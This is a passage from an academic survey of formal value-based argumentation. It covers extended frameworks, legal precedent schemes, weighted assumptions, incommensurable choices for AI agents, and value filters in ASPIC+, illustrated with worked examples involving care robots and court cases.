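In Verheij's DefLog, a ranking such as *life* > *property* is a sentence that can block an attack, and other sentences can support or oppose the ranking. *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, by Modgil and Bench-Capon, applies the same idea to Dung's framework by letting arguments attack attacks as well as other arguments. People can then argue about how values rank while they argue about what to do.

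### Arguments that attack attacks

An *extended argumentation framework* has three parts, ⟨Args, R, D⟩:

- Args is a set of arguments.
- R is the usual attack relation between arguments.
- D records which arguments attack which attacks. If D contains (C, (A, B)), then C attacks A's attack on B.

If C attacks A's attack on B, and C′ attacks B's attack on A, then C and C′ express opposite preferences, so they must also attack each other.

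Whether an attack succeeds now depends on which other arguments a reasoner accepts. A defeats B relative to a set of arguments S if A attacks B and no member of S attacks that attack.

Suppose again that Hal has no money to compensate Carla. The dispute contains four arguments:

- A: Hal should take the insulin, because it will save his life.
- B: Hal should leave the insulin, because it is Carla's property.
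- P: Life matters more than property.
- Q: Property matters more than life.

A and B attack each other, and so do P and Q. P also attacks B's attack on A, and Q attacks A's attack on B. A reasoner who accepts P can disregard B's attack on A, so {A, P} is admissible, and {B, Q} is admissible for the same reason. {A, Q} is not admissible, because Q cancels A's attack on B and leaves A undefended. {A} alone is not admissible either, because A's only defence against B is an attack that Q attacks, and nothing in the set attacks Q. The preferred extensions are therefore {A, P} and {B, Q}.

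The deadlock over the insulin is now a deadlock over how to rank the values. To break it, someone has to add an argument U that attacks Q's attack on P. For U, Modgil and Bench-Capon use an *audience argument*, a statement that the audience puts life first. P then defeats Q, and {A, P, U} is the only preferred extension.

A program could also settle a conflict between values with a reason for preferring one of them. In one example, two people disagree about the weather. One prefers the BBC's forecast of sunshine because the BBC is more trustworthy, while the other prefers CNN's forecast of rain because statistics show that CNN is more accurate. The second speaker wins by adding that statistics are a better basis for comparison than instinct. Hal could similarly argue that people can replace property but not a life.

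### Rewriting the framework

A program can turn an extended framework into an ordinary one. For A's attack on B, it adds the arguments "A is not acceptable" and "A defeats B". It then replaces the direct attack with a chain of three attacks, in which A attacks "A is not acceptable", which attacks "A defeats B", which attacks B. If a reasoner accepts A, then "A is not acceptable" fails, "A defeats B" survives and B fails, as before. But "A defeats B" is now an argument, so Q can attack it in the ordinary way. Hal's four arguments become twelve, with fourteen attacks between them.

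Modgil and Bench-Capon prove that this rewriting is correct for *hierarchical* frameworks, in which the arguments form levels and every attack on an attack comes from the level directly above. Hal's dispute has this shape, with actions at the bottom, rankings of values above them and audiences at the top. An original argument belongs to every preferred extension of the extended framework exactly when it belongs to every preferred extension of the rewritten one. The same is true of belonging to at least one preferred extension.

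For a fixed audience, a program that deletes failed attacks also produces an ordinary Dung framework, but it loses the ranking. This approach keeps the ranking as an argument, along with the objections to it. It can even include every possible audience at once, in which case the objectively acceptable arguments are those in every preferred extension. This soon becomes impractical, because ten values need only 90 arguments of the form "this value matters more than that one" but have 3,628,800 complete orderings.

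### How a debate can produce a ranking

Searle objected that people seldom begin with a ranking of their preferences and more often arrive at one by reasoning about what to do. Modgil and Bench-Capon therefore describe a game in which the ranking emerges as two players defend and attack an argument.

Their example has the same structure as the circle in which X attacks Y, Y attacks Z and Z attacks X, where X promotes life and the other two promote property. Every audience accepts X, but in earlier games a player had to choose a ranking in order to defend it. In the new game, the proponent puts forward X and the opponent answers that Z defeats it. The game continues as follows:

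1. The proponent claims that life outranks property, which would make Z's attack fail. The opponent can only reply that property outranks life.
2. The proponent withdraws the claim and argues instead that Z is unacceptable because Y defeats it.
3. The opponent needs to reply that X defeats Y. But X promotes life and Y promotes property, so this attack fails for anyone who puts property first, as the opponent now does.

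The proponent wins without committing to any ranking of the values. Someone defending Z, which is acceptable only if life is ranked first, must commit to that ranking, but the opponent need not agree with it.

The game shows which rankings a position depends on, but it gives no reason to think those rankings are right. In the first game, the proponent wins by using a claim that the opponent was forced to make. With three or more values, a player could also commit to life over property, property over comfort and comfort over life, because only directly opposite rankings attack each other. Audience arguments would prevent this because each one represents a complete ordering, but the game omits them.

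### Rankings from past decisions

Courts rank values whenever they decide a case in which values conflict. Bench-Capon, Prakken and colleagues, in *Argument Schemes for Reasoning with Legal Cases Using Values*, use ASPIC+ to derive rankings from such decisions. The ranking of arguments in ASPIC+ is normally part of the machinery, but they write the ranking of values as a formula, *preferred*(v₁, v₂), so an argument can have it as a conclusion. Their three basic schemes are:

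- If a case has a certain feature, and deciding for one side when that feature is present promotes a value, then deciding the case for that side promotes the value.
- If a court decided an earlier case for the side that promoted v₁ and against the side that promoted v₂, then v₁ is preferred to v₂.
- If deciding the present case for one side promotes v₁, deciding for the other promotes v₂, and v₁ is preferred to v₂, then the first side should win.

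The schemes have been applied to *Young v Hitchens*, a case from 1844. Young, a commercial fisherman, was closing his net around a catch when Hitchens went in and took the fish. Young did not yet possess the fish, so deciding for Hitchens promotes legal clarity, while deciding for Young promotes economic worth because he was earning a living. Young can cite *Keeble v Hickeringill*, in which the court sided with Keeble, a commercial duck hunter, after Hickeringill maliciously scared the ducks away from Keeble's pond. Under the second scheme, that decision shows that economic worth is preferred to clarity.

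However, Hitchens also fished for a living. A fourth scheme lets him undercut Young's argument for overlooking the most important value on Hitchens's side. Economic worth now supports both men and cancels out, so clarity decides the case and Hitchens wins, as he did in court.

A program can compare sets of values by cancelling the shared ones and comparing the best of the rest, but it could also count the values on each side or use any other ordering of sets. Bench-Capon and colleagues also consider how strongly each value is promoted, which they illustrate with *California v Carney*. The police had searched a mobile home in a San Diego car park without a warrant because Carney was dealing drugs from it. In the majority's view, the search strongly promoted urgency, while forbidding it would only weakly have promoted privacy, since the home was in use as a vehicle. In a 1925 decision about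 a car on a highway, the court had preferred strong urgency to weak privacy.

The minority replied that the police could have obtained a warrant, so strict observance of the constitution also counted against the search. A 1979 decision about a suitcase had ranked weak privacy and strong observance together above strong urgency. The two precedents are compatible, and a judge could accept both and still side with the police by denying that they had time to get a warrant. Writing out the rankings shows that the judges need not disagree about them.

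An earlier program by Chorley predicted decisions by weighting values and features and adding up the results. Bench-Capon and colleagues object that such a calculation does not show how the precedents led to the weights. Their own schemes do show this, but they rely on the strong assumption that the value a court favoured in one case is more important in other cases too. Precedents can also conflict, and the program then needs a reason to give one priority.

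### Weights for facts but not for principles

*Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) also uses numbers, but assigns them to the facts of the case rather than to ethical principles. In *assumption-based argumentation*, an argument derives its conclusion from assumptions using rules, and an opponent can attack only the assumptions. The paper treats principles as assumptions. In its program, an attack weighs as much as the lowest-weighted fact behind it. The user sets an *inconsistency budget* and may ignore any attack whose weight does not exceed it.

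In the main example, a care robot brings medication to a patient who refuses it. The risk of harm without the medication has weight 7, and the refusal has weight 9. Beneficence supports giving the medication, while respect for autonomy supports withholding it. Each principle attacks the other, and both facts play a part in each attack, so both attacks weigh 7.

With a budget of zero, there are two extensions, one for each principle. With a budget of 7, there is a third, which contains both principles and so supports both giving and withholding the medication. The robot cannot do both, so this extension is useful only as a measure of how much conflict the user would have to overlook. To decide, Baldi and colleagues compare the weights of the two actions. Withholding the medication has a weight of 9 and giving it has a weight of 7, so the result slightly favours respecting the refusal. A human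 operator can overrule the program's choice.

This recommendation does rely on comparing the principles, because it treats a point of risk as equal to a point of reluctance. It is also sensitive to the risk estimate. The example assumes a risk of 0.7 for a patient who scores 9 out of 10 for severity of illness and 8 for reduced mental capacity, but Baldi and colleagues also describe a risk-assessment system that gives a patient with the same scores a risk of 95 per cent. With that figure, the program would favour giving the medication. In addition, reduced mental capacity only increases the risk in the model, although it could also be a reason to give the patient's refusal less weight.

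### Linking rankings and numbers

A developer may have reliable numbers for some comparisons and only a rough ranking for others. Verheij (2016), in *Formalizing value-guided argumentation for ethical systems design*, proposes a model that can connect the two. A *case model* is a finite set of cases with a total ordering by preference, which may include ties. Each case is a consistent description of a situation, and no two cases can be true together. Arguments can then have three degrees of strength:

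- An argument is *coherent* if its premises and conclusion are true together in at least one case.
- It is *presumptively valid* if they are true together in a case that ranks at least as high as every other case in which the premises are true.
- It is *conclusive* if it is coherent and the conclusion is true in every case in which the premises are true.

In Verheij's driving example, one fixed ordering of cases supports different actions in different circumstances. The example ranks three cases from best to worst: driving on as normal, stopping abruptly when there is a risk of collision, and braking carefully when there is a risk of collision and another car is close behind. If the driver knows only that there is a risk of collision, the best case that matches is the abrupt stop. If there is also a car close behind, only the third case matches, so the driver should brake carefully.

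Verheij developed the model for reasoning about evidence, where methods based on probability often need more numbers than are available. Since the ordering is total, we can always assign numbers that respect it, such as 3, 2 and 1. Only the order matters, so 300, 20 and 1 would make the same arguments presumptively valid. A developer can therefore start with a ranking and add numbers later, or start with numbers and derive the ranking.

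The model can also represent how a ranking changes. For decades, New York courts applied the law of the place where an accident happened, so in 1959 this rule still followed conclusively for accident cases. In 1961 a court made an exception, after which the rule was only presumptively valid. In *Babcock v Jackson* (1963), two New Yorkers had been in an accident in Ontario, and the court applied New York law because the dispute was much more closely connected with New York. Verheij ranks this landmark decision above the earlier ones, which makes its rule the only presumptively valid one.

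However, the ordering ranks whole cases, so the language has no formula for "safety matters more than speed". The model also represents every conflict as either a preference or a tie, so it can only represent a driver who cannot rank speed against safety as one who finds them equally good. If driving fast and driving safely rank equally, "maximise speed" and "maximise safety" are both presumptively valid, but their combination is not.

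### When neither option is better

Suppose Ruth now cares about company as well as privacy. She has to choose between a night visit and a mattress sensor for Mrs Ellis, and she has no preference between them. She may be *indifferent*, because the options are equally good. She may be *ignorant* of something relevant, such as whether Mrs Ellis is usually awake when the visitor comes. Or the options may be *incommensurable*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

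*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) explains the *small-improvement test*, which philosophers use to tell indifference from incommensurability. Suppose the visitor could stay five minutes longer, which Ruth considers slightly better than the original visit. If the original visit and the sensor were equally good, the longer visit would be better than the sensor. If Ruth still has no preference between the longer visit and the sensor, the original options were not equally good.

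The test does not rule out ignorance, because someone who is unsure which option is better may also be unmoved by five extra minutes. We therefore have to ask a second question, about information:

| Ruth's situation | Would a small improvement settle the choice? | Would more information settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Yes | No, but she can pick either |
| Ignorance | Perhaps not | Yes, if it is the right information |
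| Incommensurability | No | No |

Wang's main example is a student of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Wang argues that the choice would still be hard if the student knew exactly how much he could contribute to the war and how unhappy his mother would be without him. A minority of philosophers disagree and think such choices are hard only because the person choosing doesn't know enough.

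Chang answers that view with a smaller example in a workshop draft, *Aligning AI with Human Values* (2025). Someone tastes two very different teas and judges that neither tastes better, and that slightly improving one would not make it taste better than the other. There seems to be no further fact for the taster to discover, since the question is only how the teas taste to that person now. A sceptic could reply that people can be wrong even about their own tastes, but would then have to explain what the hidden right answer consists of.

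### What a single number loses

A utility function that gives each option one number cannot represent Ruth's attitude. If the visit and the sensor get different numbers, the function implies a preference she does not have. If they get the same number, the longer visit, which she prefers to the original one, must get a higher number than the sensor, and she does not have that preference either. A partial order can represent her attitude because it can rank the longer visit above the original one and leave both unranked against the sensor.

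Wang suggests that a machine could use several utility functions at once, each representing one permissible way of weighing the objectives. The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. If the same option has the highest utility under every function, the machine ranks it first. Otherwise, it reports a hard choice.

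To see how this works, suppose the visit scores 3 for privacy and 7 for company, the sensor scores 8 and 2, and the longer visit scores 3 and 7.5. The table gives the weighted totals for three permissible weights:

| Weight of privacy | Weight of company | Visit | Sensor | Longer visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 4.8 |

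A machine that used only the middle row would rate the visit and the sensor equal, and would choose the longer visit once it became available. If it used all three rows, it would report a hard choice both times. A large enough improvement can still settle the choice. For example, if the visit scored 10 for company, it would beat the sensor in every row.

Wang presents this as a concept and has not tested it. The method also depends on someone choosing the range of permissible weights. If that range kept privacy's weight below 0.5, the visit would win in every row and the hard choice would disappear.

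Another common way engineers handle several objectives is *Pareto optimisation*, in which the program lists every option that no other option can improve on in one respect without being worse in another. Both the visit and the sensor would be on the list. But as Wang points out, so would both options in a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, because the second is still better in one respect, the cake. The list therefore does not separate hard choices from easy ones.

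Wang concludes that AI agents designed as optimisers cannot identify hard choices. Training them on more human choices would not easily help, because the same choice can be made for different reasons. Someone who books a holiday in Lisbon instead of Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or found the choice hard and come to prefer Lisbon after thinking it over. The booking looks the same in all three cases. Wang treats language models separately, because they can easily describe a choice as hard. In Wang's view, they only play the role of a decision-maker, and no study has shown that they can tell incommensurability from equality or uncertainty.

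This conclusion does not hold for every program. Lorini's logic compares options by the sets of values they satisfy, and it left the visit and the sensor unranked once Ruth cared about company.

### What a machine should do with a hard choice

Chang thinks machines should report hard choices to people. The proposal is based on a fourth way options can compare, besides better, worse and equally good. Two options are *on a par* if they are very different, each is better in some respects, and they are in the same overall range of value. A machine could then give four outputs: choose the first option, choose the second, flip a coin, or report a hard choice.

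In Chang's example, a machine ranks applicants for a job at a factory. Arun is very productive but poor at solving problems and working in a team, while Bing is less productive but creative and good with colleagues. The machine reports that they are on a par, and the hiring committee can respond in two ways:

- It can *commit* to productivity as something that the firm stands for. The machine then makes the smallest change to the weight of productivity that puts Arun ahead and keeps its earlier rankings intact. It uses the new weight for later applicants.
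- It can *drift*, which means choosing Arun for good reasons without deciding that productivity matters more. The machine records the choice but continues to treat the two applicants as a hard case.

Chang argues that a machine cannot replace the committee by predicting what it would decide, because only an actual commitment changes what the committee values. If the committee only pretended to commit, the machine would start ranking applicants whom the committee finds hard to separate, and it might report a hard choice where the committee sees an obvious winner.

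The smallest change that Chang asks for may not exist. If the machine has already ranked a creative applicant just above a productive one, any increase in weight large enough to put Arun ahead might reverse that ranking. The results also depend on the order in which applicants arrive, since an early hard case changes the weights for later applicants. Chang accepts this because people's values also develop through the choices they happen to face.

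Wang agrees that people should make some of these choices but doubts that they can make them all. A self-driving car may face many hard choices on one journey, and handing each of them to the driver would be dangerous. The machine could instead pick at random or resolve the choice itself. A random pick is fine for choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, but it seems wrong for a choice like the one Sartre's student faced.

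In Wang's sense, an agent *resolves* a hard choice if it deliberates by reconsidering what it wants and so comes to prefer one option. Machines cannot yet do this as people do, because even those that modify their own objectives do so within procedures that people designed. Giving them this ability could make their objectives harder to track and lead them away from what people want. People may also want to reserve some decisions about values for themselves. But if machines should ever be accountable for hard choices, random picks would not be enough, because they break the link between an agent's own states and what it does. Wang does not decide between these considerations.

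A designer could ask people to settle foreseeable hard choices in advance, as a middle course between handing over every choice and handing over none. For example, Ruth could decide in the afternoon which option the machine should use at night. This would not help with conflicts nobody foresaw.

### Values of different kinds

Another way to reduce the number of unranked pairs is to arrange values in a hierarchy. Teze, Perelló-Moragues and colleagues (2019), in *Practical reasoning using values*, do this for policy-makers deciding how farmers should use water. They call the values incommensurable, by which they mean that the values share no unit of measurement. A person can still rank such values, for example by putting health above wealth, without converting one into the other.

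In their example, general well-being divides into environmental protection and social well-being, and social well-being divides into economic development and workers' well-being. A policy-maker may rank only *siblings*, which are values with the same parent. This rule prevents ranking economic development against social well-being, which would make little sense because an action that promotes the first thereby promotes the second.

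A ranking of two sibling values in the hierarchy also applies to everything beneath them. If the policy-maker puts environmental protection above social well-being, environmental protection also outranks economic development and workers' well-being, so one judgement yields three comparisons. Teze and colleagues note that if two siblings are unranked, every value under one remains unranked against every value under the other. The hierarchy also allows no exceptions, so if tidy riverbanks counted as a form of environmental protection, they would outrank safe working conditions.

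To choose between plans, the program has to compare the sets of values they promote. The strictest criterion prefers a plan only if each of its values ranks at least as high as every value of the rival plan. A looser criterion requires that each of the rival's values has an equal or better counterpart in the plan, and that the plan has at least one value that none of the rival's values match.

Suppose the water is clean and there are two plans for raising farmers' incomes. One subsidises fertiliser and then controls its use, which promotes economic development, workers' well-being and environmental protection. The other modernises irrigation, which promotes only economic development. The strictest criterion does not choose between them, because workers' well-being and economic development are not ranked against each other. The looser criterion selects the fertiliser plan. Teze and colleagues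 attribute this choice to a different criterion, but under their definitions the missing ranking prevents that criterion from selecting the plan too.

A more serious problem is that the program counts only the values a plan promotes. Suppose the authorities cannot supervise how farmers use fertiliser, so the only alternative to irrigation is a subsidy without controls. The subsidy promotes economic development and workers' well-being but pollutes the water. Under the looser criterion, the subsidy still beats irrigation, which leaves the water clean, even though the policy-maker ranks environmental protection highest. To avoid this, the program would need to record which values an action demotes, as Atkinson and Bench-Capon's transition systems do.

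### Do explicit values settle the conflict?

All these methods need someone to supply what decides the conflict, whether that is an audience argument, a precedent, a scale for measuring risk or a committee's commitment. Naming privacy and company as values does not produce a ranking of them if Ruth has none.

Naming the values can still make the choice easier, even when they cannot be ranked. A program that represents Ruth's conflict as one between privacy and company can look for an option that serves both, such as using the sensor at night and visiting after breakfast. It can also check whether the conflict depends on a fact. If Mrs Ellis sleeps through most of the visits, they provide little company, and the case for the sensor becomes much stronger. A program that stores only an unranked pair of options cannot do either.

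However, a partial order does not show why two values are unranked. Ruth may have tried to rank them and failed, or nobody may have asked her. Bench-Capon's framework also does not distinguish unranked values from tied ones, because two arguments that attack each other produce two extensions in either case. The small-improvement test does not help, because value labels have no degrees. The argument for a slightly longer visit has the same label, *company*, as the argument for the original one.

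An extended framework works better if people add preference arguments only when they want to defend them. It then contains no preference arguments if nobody has proposed a ranking, and if people have proposed opposite rankings, it contains both, along with any reasons for them. A richer language could also have separate formulas for "these values are equally important" and "neither value is more important, but they are not equally important either", so that Ruth could defend one of these claims and Owen could attack it. The difference would affect what the machine does next. A coin toss is reasonable if two options are equally good, and more information may help if Ruth doesn't know enough to compare them, but neither will resolve a choice between incommensurable options.

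## Can values decide which reasons an agent puts forward?

Values can affect a debate before anyone has to choose between arguments. Suppose Ruth refuses to argue from Mrs Ellis's diary because she thinks nobody should have read it. She then never builds an argument from the diary, even if it would support her side.

Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* uses values to decide which attacks between finished arguments succeed. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's transition systems, values also help to generate arguments, but an agent can still use every fact in its model. Zurek and Wyner's *Towards a Formal Framework for Motivated Argumentation and the Roots of Conflict* (2022) aims to model *motivated reasoning*, in which people build their case from the information that suits their values. For example, two people shopping for a camera may see the same list of features but cite different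 ones to justify their choices.

### Weights and limits

Wallner, Wyner and Zurek (2024), in *Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+*, define a *value-based reasoning framework* (VBF) as a set of agents, a set of propositions, a set of values and an ordered scale, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 3. Two functions connect them:

- ValProp(α, v, p) is the weight that agent α gives to proposition *p* under value *v*.
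- ValLimit(α, v) is the lowest weight under *v* that α will accept.

A proposition passes the agent's filter if its weight is not below the limit for any value:

Base(α) = {p : for every value v, not ValProp(α, v, p) < ValLimit(α, v)}

An agent can also answer "?" instead of a number to show that it is indifferent. No number is higher or lower than "?", so this answer never excludes a proposition.

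Zurek and Wyner illustrate the limit with the example of coffee. Someone who cares little about taste has a low limit for it and drinks both good and bad coffee, while someone with a high limit drinks only good coffee. Fewer propositions therefore pass a higher limit.

Wallner and colleagues give a numerical example with two agents, two values and one proposition. To make it concrete, let the agents be Owen and Ruth, the values safety and privacy, and the proposition "a camera watches Mrs Ellis at night".

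| | Owen | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for safety | 2 | 1 |
| Weight of the camera under safety | 3 | 2 |
| Limit for privacy | 1 | 3 |
| Weight of the camera under privacy | 2 | 2 |
| Result | passes | fails, because 2 < 3 |

Owen and Ruth both give the camera a 2 for how well it respects privacy, but they differ in how much privacy they demand.

The filter never compares one value with another, so it works even for values that nobody can rank. Ruth's limits, for example, don't rank privacy against safety. But one low weight is enough to exclude a proposition, so Ruth would reject the camera even if she gave it the highest possible weight for safety. Wyner and Zurek (2025), in *Satisfaction in Negotiation by Structured Values and Propositions*, relax this rule for negotiations, letting agents give up propositions tied to less important values in return for propositions tied to more important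 ones.

The filter also doesn't help an agent choose when several options pass or when none does. In *Values, Preferences, and the Root of Moral Conflict*, Morgan and Wyner (2026) add preferences that rank actions, and describe moral conflict as a situation where no single action respects all of an agent's values.

### Judges who agree for different reasons

Wyner and Zurek (2023), in *On Legal Teleological Reasoning*, apply the filter to *Escola v Coca-Cola Bottling Co.*, a 1944 California case. Gladys Escola, a waitress, was putting away bottles of Coca-Cola when one exploded in her hand. Chief Justice Gibson decided for her because the company had control of the bottle when the alleged negligence took place. Justice Traynor agreed with the result but argued that manufacturers should be liable for injuries from their products even when they were not negligent.

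The model has two values, individual responsibility and the public good. The first judge, who reasons like Gibson, has a limit of 3 for responsibility and 1 for the public good. The second, who reasons like Traynor, has limits of 2 and 3. Each cell of the table lists the weight under responsibility first, then the weight under the public good.

| Proposition | First judge (limits 3, 1) | Second judge (limits 2, 3) |
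|---|---|---|
| The company had control at the relevant time | 3, 2: passes | 3, 1: fails |
| Manufacturers are better prepared for the costs of injury | 1, 2: fails | 2, 3: passes |
| The company should compensate Escola | 3, 2: passes | 3, 3: passes |

Both judges can vote for compensation while relying on different premises. Wyner and Zurek present the model as describing how judges behave, and do not claim that judges ought to reason this way.

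As a description, it is hard to test with a single case, because Wyner and Zurek chose the numbers to fit the opinions and many other numbers would produce the same two sets of propositions. There is also a simpler explanation for why the second judge, Traynor, didn't mention control. An argument for liability without negligence doesn't need to establish who was negligent, so he could have left the point out as irrelevant even if it didn't conflict with any of his values.

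### A knowledge base for each agent

To connect the filter to ASPIC+, Wallner and colleagues start with premises and rules that all agents share. A program then makes a separate version for each agent:

1. It removes every ordinary premise that fails the agent's filter.
2. For every proposition *p* that fails, it adds ¬*p* as an ordinary premise.
3. It removes every defeasible rule that has a failed proposition among its conditions or as its conclusion, or whose name fails the filter.
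4. It keeps all axioms and strict rules.

The program does not filter the axioms, because ASPIC+ does not allow attacks on them. If it filtered them too, two agents could hold contradictory axioms, and neither could attack the other's.

Wallner and colleagues illustrate the method with a theory of three premises and four rules. They use letters, but the same structure fits a discussion about Mrs Ellis:

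- Premises: *alone* (she is alone at night), *bruises* (she has bruises), *diary* (her diary records two falls)
- *bruises* ⇒ *fell*
- *fell*, *alone* ⇒ *help* (she needs help at night)
- *diary* ⇒ *help*
- *help* ⇒ *visits* (the carers should arrange night visits)

Everything passes Owen's filter, so he has two arguments for the visits, one from the bruises and one from the diary. Ruth's filter excludes *diary*. Her premises are *alone*, *bruises* and ¬*diary*, and she has no rule that leads from the diary to *help*. She still argues for *visits*, but only from the bruises.

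Ruth's arguments do not conflict with one another, and neither do Owen's. The two sets conflict with each other because Ruth's premise ¬*diary* attacks each of Owen's arguments that uses the diary.

### Agreement without a shared defence

Wallner and colleagues determine what a group accepts by computing each agent's grounded extension and keeping the arguments that appear in all of them. They prove that the resulting set never contains two arguments that attack each other. However, it may contain an argument that the group cannot defend.

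Their example has four ordinary premises, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and three strict rules: *a* → ¬*c*, *b* → ¬*c* and *c* → ¬*d*. We can use Hal and Carla to give the letters a meaning:

- *d*: Hal may take the insulin.
- *c*: Carla needs the insulin herself, in which case Hal may not take it.
- *a*: Carla has a spare dose, so she does not need this one.
- *b*: Carla can buy more tonight, so she does not need this one.

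The first agent's filter excludes *b*, perhaps because someone had to look at Carla's bank statement to learn it. The second agent's filter excludes *a*, perhaps because someone had to search her cupboards. The first agent uses *a* to defeat the objection from *c*, and the second uses *b*. The only argument both accept is *d*.

But the objection that Carla needs the insulin attacks *d*, and the shared set contains no reply to it. The set {*d*} is therefore not admissible for either agent or in the original theory. The first agent also holds ¬*b*, while the second holds ¬*a*, so each rejects the premise the other relies on.

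Whether this matters depends on what the agreement is for. Judges on a panel can vote for the same outcome without sharing a reason, and Escola gets her compensation either way. But if Carla asks the two agents why Hal was allowed to take her insulin, they have no joint answer. Their agreement is also fragile, because either agent loses its answer to the objection if it learns that its premise is false.

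### Unacceptable or false?

Ruth rejects the diary as evidence because she thinks nobody should have read it. The program then gives her the premise that the diary does not record two falls, although she may know that it does. Wallner and colleagues add this negation so that an agent can argue against the use of a proposition it rejects, but a person can refuse to argue from a claim that is true.

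Wallner and colleagues recognise this difference. In a footnote, they consider the argument that we should kill half of humanity to avoid overpopulation, and note that someone can accept the propositions and the rule as true yet reject the argument as illegitimate. Their formal method cannot express that attitude towards an ordinary premise, because an agent either accepts *p* or holds ¬*p*.

Ruth also cannot learn that she is wrong. Wallner and colleagues prove that the negation of every proposition an agent filters out belongs to that agent's grounded extension. The program has removed the premise *diary*, along with any defeasible rule that could lead to it, so nothing in Ruth's knowledge base can attack ¬*diary*. Even if Owen showed her the open diary, her extension would stay the same until someone changed her weights or limits.

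The same problem arises with the *Escola* judges. Wyner and Zurek say that neither judge's justification attacks the other's, since the propositions do not exclude each other. In the ASPIC+ version, the second judge would have the premise that the company did *not* have control of the bottle. That premise contradicts the first judge on a question of fact, and its only basis is a low weight under the public good.

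The earlier versions of the framework distinguished acceptability from truth. Zurek and Wyner state that passing the filter does not make a proposition true, or even believed. They also define a kind of conflict that does not require negation. Two lines of reasoning are *subjectively incompatible* if each uses a proposition that the other agent's filter excludes. If only one does, the conflict is asymmetrical. Under this definition, Ruth can object to Owen's use of the diary without denying what is in it.

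ASPIC+ already supports undercutting, which suits Ruth's objection better. If the rule *diary* ⇒ *help* is named d2, she could use a rule such as *private* ⇒ ¬d2, meaning that nobody should draw this conclusion from a private diary. The contents of the diary would remain true, and the argument would show why she objects. Owen could reply that Mrs Ellis asked them to read it. But Ruth would need an undercutting argument for every rule that uses the diary.

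Adding the negation causes no trouble if the proposition is a proposal. An agent who finds it unacceptable that a camera should watch Mrs Ellis already holds that a camera should not watch her. The filter therefore suits claims about what to do much better than claims about what is true.

### Filtering what an action brings about

In *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024) apply the filter only to proposals of this kind. They add it to STRIPS, a planning language from 1971 that describes an action by what must be true or false beforehand and what the action makes true or false. In their version, an agent may perform an action only if everything the action makes true passes the agent's filter.

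In an example from Wyner and colleagues, an unacceptable proposition is true at the start. Suppose it is "the bedroom camera is on". The agent may use either of two plans to reach its goal, one that switches the camera off along the way and one that leaves it on. Wyner and colleagues then add an action that achieves the goal but also makes it true that the camera is on, and their Prolog program correctly excludes this action. They also define a stricter rule, under which an action must remove any unacceptable proposition among its preconditions.

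Wyner and colleagues compare the system to *satisficing consequentialism*, the view that an act is permissible if its consequences are good enough, even if they are not the best available. The comparison doesn't quite fit the basic rule, which distinguishes between bringing about a bad state and leaving one in place. A plan with the forbidden action would end in the same state as the permitted plan that leaves the camera on, so if only consequences mattered, the rule would treat both plans alike.

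### From private filters to reasons between people

A household robot often has to choose between people whose values differ, so it needs a way to compare their reasons. Using only what their extensions share is of little help. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that must either hit a pedestrian or swerve and get scratched. The pedestrian has a very strong reason for swerving, and the owner has a weak reason against it. But if the owner does not accept swerving, it is not in the shared set, and this method may recommend nothing.

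Marcos-Vidal and colleagues turn instead to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's *contractualism*. In the formula quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an act is wrong if it would be ruled out by principles that nobody could reasonably reject as the basis of a free and informed agreement. Three conditions limit the reasons people can give for rejecting a principle:

- Reasons are *personal*: they concern the interests of someone whom the principle affects.
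- They are *individual*: they concern the effect on one person, so nobody can add up small complaints from many people.
- They are *generic*: anyone in the same position could give them, whatever their particular tastes.

Marcos-Vidal and colleagues represent such reasons as premises of the form pᵥ(α), each tied to one proposition, one value and one person. If *s* means that a piece of information is sensitive, then s_privacy(Ann) means that the information gives Ann a reason based on privacy. The program tests each premise separately against Ann's limit for that value, so a low weight under one value does not remove her reasons under another. All the premises go into a single theory, in which one person's argument can attack another's.

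In the framework of Wallner and colleagues, the filter makes a proposition unacceptable if its weight is below the limit. Here, a weight below the limit means that the proposition affects the value too little for the person to raise it. A failed premise is still replaced by its negation, but ¬s_privacy(Ann) means only that Ann has no privacy reason, not that any fact about the world is false. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues recommend making facts axioms, so that people can dispute only the moral reasons. This avoids the problem with the diary, but another system must get the facts right first.

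### The secret cigarette

A robot knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette. The smoker's partner is now talking to the robot, which has to decide whether to tell. Let *tell* stand for telling the partner. Every limit is 2, and the weights of *s* are:

| | Smoker | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 |

The partner's privacy weight is below the limit, so the program adds ¬s_privacy(partner). The other three premises pass. The axioms state that the smoker owns the information and has not consented to its disclosure, and that the partner would receive it. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues use four rules, here with slightly simplified names:

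- r1: *owner*(x), ¬*receiver*(x) ⇒ *concern*(x)
- r2: *concern*(x), s_privacy(x) ⇒ ¬*tell*
- r3: *consent*(x), *owner*(x) ⇒ ¬r2(x)
- r4: *receiver*(x), s_autonomy(x) ⇒ *tell*

The program uses r1 and r2 to build an argument against telling, based on the smoker's privacy. It uses r4 to build an argument for telling, because the information would help the partner make better-informed choices. The smoker's autonomy premise also passed the filter, but it produces no argument, since r4 applies only to the person who receives the information. The axioms and rules therefore prevent people from raising objections they are not entitled to raise.

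The two arguments attack each other. The program assigns the weight of each argument's moral reason to the last rule in that argument, then compares the arguments by the last-link method. Privacy has a weight of 3 and autonomy a weight of 2, so only the privacy argument's attack succeeds and the robot keeps the secret.

Small changes would alter this result. If the smoker had consented, r3 would undercut r2 and the robot would tell. If the partner's autonomy had a weight of 3, each argument would defeat the other, and the grounded extension would contain neither *tell* nor ¬*tell*.

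### How faithful is it to Scanlon?
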